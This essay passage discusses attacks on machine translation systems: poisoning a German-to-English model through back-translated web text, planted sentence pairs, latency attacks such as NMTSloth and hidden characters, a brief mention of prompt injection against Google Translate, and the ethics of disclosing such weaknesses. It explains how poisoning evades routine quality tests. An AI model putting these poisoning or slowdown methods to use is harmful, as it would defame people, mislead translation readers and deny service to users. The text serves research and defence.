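Wang and colleagues poisoned a German-to-English model through back-translation, a common way to get more training data. A developer takes English sentences from the web, translates them into German with another model, and adds the pairs to the training data. An attacker can plant an English sentence that calls Albert Einstein "dopey". If the other model leaves "dopey" out of the German, the pair teaches the German-to-English model to translate "Albert Einstein" as "dopey Albert Einstein". The attack therefore works best with sentences whose German translation omits the added word.

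To imitate a language with little data, the researchers trained the model on 200,000 translated pairs and 200,000 English sentences, plus 1,024 poisoned sentences. The table shows how often the planted word appeared when the model translated clean German sentences about the target.

| Planted phrase | Any poisoned sentences | Only sentences whose German omits the word |
|---|---|---|
| dopey Albert Einstein | 68.8% | 50.4% |
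| madman Van Gogh | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| wholesome cigarette | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| flat earth | 2.6% | 40.1% |

"Earth" is harder to attack because the training data contains many correct translations of it. Selecting the sentences mattered much more with a larger training set. With 5 million translated pairs and 5 million English sentences, 1,024 unselected sentences put "dopey" into only 0.7% of the translations about Einstein. The same number of selected sentences, about 0.02% of the English text, worked very well. The poisoned model scored 33.5 BLEU on a normal test and the clean one scored 33.1, so routine testing would not have revealed the attack.

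*A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (2020) describes an attack that plants complete pairs of sentences. It succeeded at least 65% of the time with only 32 planted pairs among 200,000. Common phrases were again harder to attack, because a planted translation such as "stop refugees" competes with many correct examples of "help refugees".

A 0.02% share of poisoned text in the training data was enough for the attack to work, but Wang and colleagues added the sentences themselves, so their result doesn't show how hard it is to get them there. A real attacker would have to publish the sentences where a company's software would collect them, and get them past any filters the company uses. But bad translation pairs do reach real systems by accident. Guerreiro and colleagues traced toxic output from several models to wrong translations in the web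 text used to build the models' training data.

Defences against poisoning are only partly effective. Wang and colleagues repeated human translations in the training data to make the model rely on them more. In the small test this lowered translation quality by more than 2 BLEU points, and in the large one the attack still succeeded 43% of the time. Finishing training on data that the developer trusts may work better. In the experiments with planted pairs, further training on clean data made the earlier poisoning ineffective. However, trusted translations are hardest to find for languages with little translated text.

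### Making a translator slow

An attack can also make users wait, because an edit that delays the decoder's end-of-sentence marker makes the translation longer and slower to produce. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes NMTSloth, a program that searches for such edits. In three public translation systems, changing one character or token increased the running time by 85% to 3,153% on an ordinary processor and by 76% to 1,953% on graphics processors. With the largest increase, a translation that normally takes one second would take more than 32 seconds.

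Boucher and colleagues report that hidden characters also slowed a model down by a factor of at least two. The attack therefore needs no visible change to the text, although the slowdown is smaller than in the worst cases for NMTSloth.

The harm depends on where the model runs. Many slow requests to a shared service could delay everyone who uses it. On a phone, the altered text used more than 30 times as much battery as normal text, which could be serious for a traveller or refugee who has no other way to communicate. Limiting the output length would prevent the worst delays, but a low limit would also cut off long, correct translations. These results give no reason to think that a slowdown is as dangerous as a fluent mistranslation, since users can at least notice a slowdown.

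### Did developers fix the weaknesses?

The case for publishing depends on developers acting on what they learn. Wallace and colleagues reported their attacks to Google, Bing and Systran and shared their proposed defence, but their ethics statement doesn't mention a response. Boucher and colleagues write that they followed standard disclosure procedures. In a later chapter, Boucher described Google Translate turning "PayPal", spelled with a look-alike letter, into the Russian word for "father". He based the chapter on the 2021 paper, so the example doesn't show whether Google had fixed the problem by 2024.

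According to He and colleagues, some of the errors they had published soon disappeared from Google Translate and Bing. The timing suggests that the companies were responding, but both update their systems anyway. Research on gender bias by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola and by Stanovsky and colleagues also embarrassed the companies, and Wallace and colleagues argue that it led to better systems. They cite a 2020 post in which Google described a new way to reduce the bias. This is limited support for publishing attacks, because those studies mostly measured errors on ordinary sentences. In 2025, other researchers still found gender bias in several translation models.

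The best documented fixes are in other software. Boucher and a colleague found that hidden characters could make computer code look harmless to a human reviewer but do something different when it ran. They told the affected organisations, waited 99 days and then published. Dozens of widely used programming tools received patches. The same characters also disrupt translation, which suggests that translation companies could fix this weakness too if they gave it the same priority. But these patches are little evidence that companies can fix weaknesses in how a model understands words, because no fixed rule can find every sentence that a model will mistranslate.

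Older research on software security also mostly favours disclosure. Boucher describes a 2004 debate in which Eric Rescorla argued, from data for 1988 to 2003, that public disclosure did not obviously deplete vulnerabilities any faster. Ashish Arora replied that disclosure after a delay was worthwhile because it pressured companies to fix bugs. A year later, Arora and colleagues presented data showing that disclosure made companies release patches significantly sooner.

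Prompt injection is a less encouraging example. Researchers had published such attacks on translators by 2024, but that didn't prevent Google Translate's failure in February 2026. Secrecy might not have prevented it either, since a Tumblr user reportedly found the method first.

### Hiding words from a translator

An attack can also protect the person who uses it. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggested making private information harder to translate, and outside translation, *Adversary for Social Good* (2023) proposes using adversarial attacks to protect personal attributes. Someone who expects the police to machine-translate their messages could misspell a name so that friends recognise it but the software doesn't.

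This protection is risky. The sender doesn't know which system the police use, and newer models translate misspelled text much better. The police can also keep a message and translate it again when they have a better model. A wrong translation may be more dangerous than a correct one, as the "good morning" arrest shows. Hiding one word can also damage the rest of the translation, and the sender would have no way to check the result.

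A dissident can use the method to hide a friend's name, but a government can also use it to hide incitement from moderators, so publishing a reliable version helps both.

Many users face a different privacy problem because current online services require them to send their text to the translation company's cloud servers. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage* and propose a benchmark for methods that protect the names of people and organisations in such text. A patient translating a medical letter needs this kind of protection because the translation has to remain correct, whereas an attack would protect the patient's name by making the letter harder to understand. Even with names hidden, a rare diagnosis or a detailed life story can identify someone.

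### Who bears the cost?

An attack often harms someone other than the person who typed the text, such as a reader of the translation or someone defamed in a poisoned model's output. In the government example, the victims would be the minority whom the hidden posts threaten.

Speakers of languages with few good translation systems have little to compare a translation with when they run into an error. Nepali was one such language in 2020. Google scored 22.1 BLEU from Nepali into English, while the best public system scored 15.1. According to Wallace and colleagues, Bing and Systran either didn't offer Nepali or translated it poorly. The researchers made a copy of Google's model that scored 22.0, but deleted it and their other copies to limit harm. Copying a model this way threatens a company's business, but releasing this copy could have given Nepali speakers a good free alternative.

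Wang and colleagues expect poisoning to work better against languages with little text, because developers working on them tend to use everything they can find, including text from doubtful sources. This is plausible but untested, since they only simulated such a language by using less German. Defences could also hurt these languages most. One defence they mention is to stop using back-translation. In their small test, a model trained only on human translations scored 18.9 BLEU, compared with about 23 for models that also used English text from the web. Much of that gap arose because the human translations were of talks, while the test used news, so the loss in practice could be smaller.

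For some patients, ordinary translation errors are already a greater danger than attacks. A doctor who relied on the invented medical conversations described in *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* would get a false account even with no attacker involved. This supports the view that research should concentrate on ordinary errors, at least for the languages where such errors occur.

The argument is weaker for German or French, where ordinary translations are mostly good. An attacker chooses the message and the moment, so an error that almost never occurs by chance can still harm the attacker's target. Migrants and people under surveillance are especially exposed, because an official may act on a translation before they can correct it. Still, both cases of real harm that Wallace and colleagues cite were accidents. One was the arrest, and the other was Google Translate's rendering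 of "sad" as "happy" in a sentence about Hong Kong becoming part of China.

Nor does research on attacks always take effort away from ordinary quality, since Cheng and colleagues' adversarial training also improved translations of clean text.

### What should researchers release?

People who favour publication generally support coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to respond, and then publishes the attack with any known defence. Boucher says that by the mid-2000s this practice had prevailed in the core of the technology industry over both the demand to publish every bug immediately and the attempt to suppress disclosure by law. It suits hidden-character attacks well because a company can add a filter in the time available. Poisoning is harder to fix, since a company may have to find the planted text and retrain the model, so the delay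 should probably be longer.

People who worry more about misuse would want researchers to publish that an attack exists, how often it succeeds and how to defend against it, but not working code or ready-made examples. This would have changed both main studies of commercial translators, since Wallace and colleagues also released their attack code. It would also make the results harder for other researchers to check. A compromise is to release code for testing open models, but to share examples that work on a live service only with the company and with researchers who ask for them. Readers would lose little, because commercial systems change so often that old examples soon stop being a useful test.

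People who care most about ordinary errors have reason to want faster disclosure, to users as well as to companies. Coordinated disclosure includes a delay so that attackers don't learn about a weakness before the company can fix it. If a translation system invents medical conversations in Dinka without being attacked, the delay doesn't serve that purpose, because there is no attacker to hide the problem from. The company may need years to collect enough Dinka text to improve the model, but a hospital that knows about the problem can call an interpreter in the meantime.
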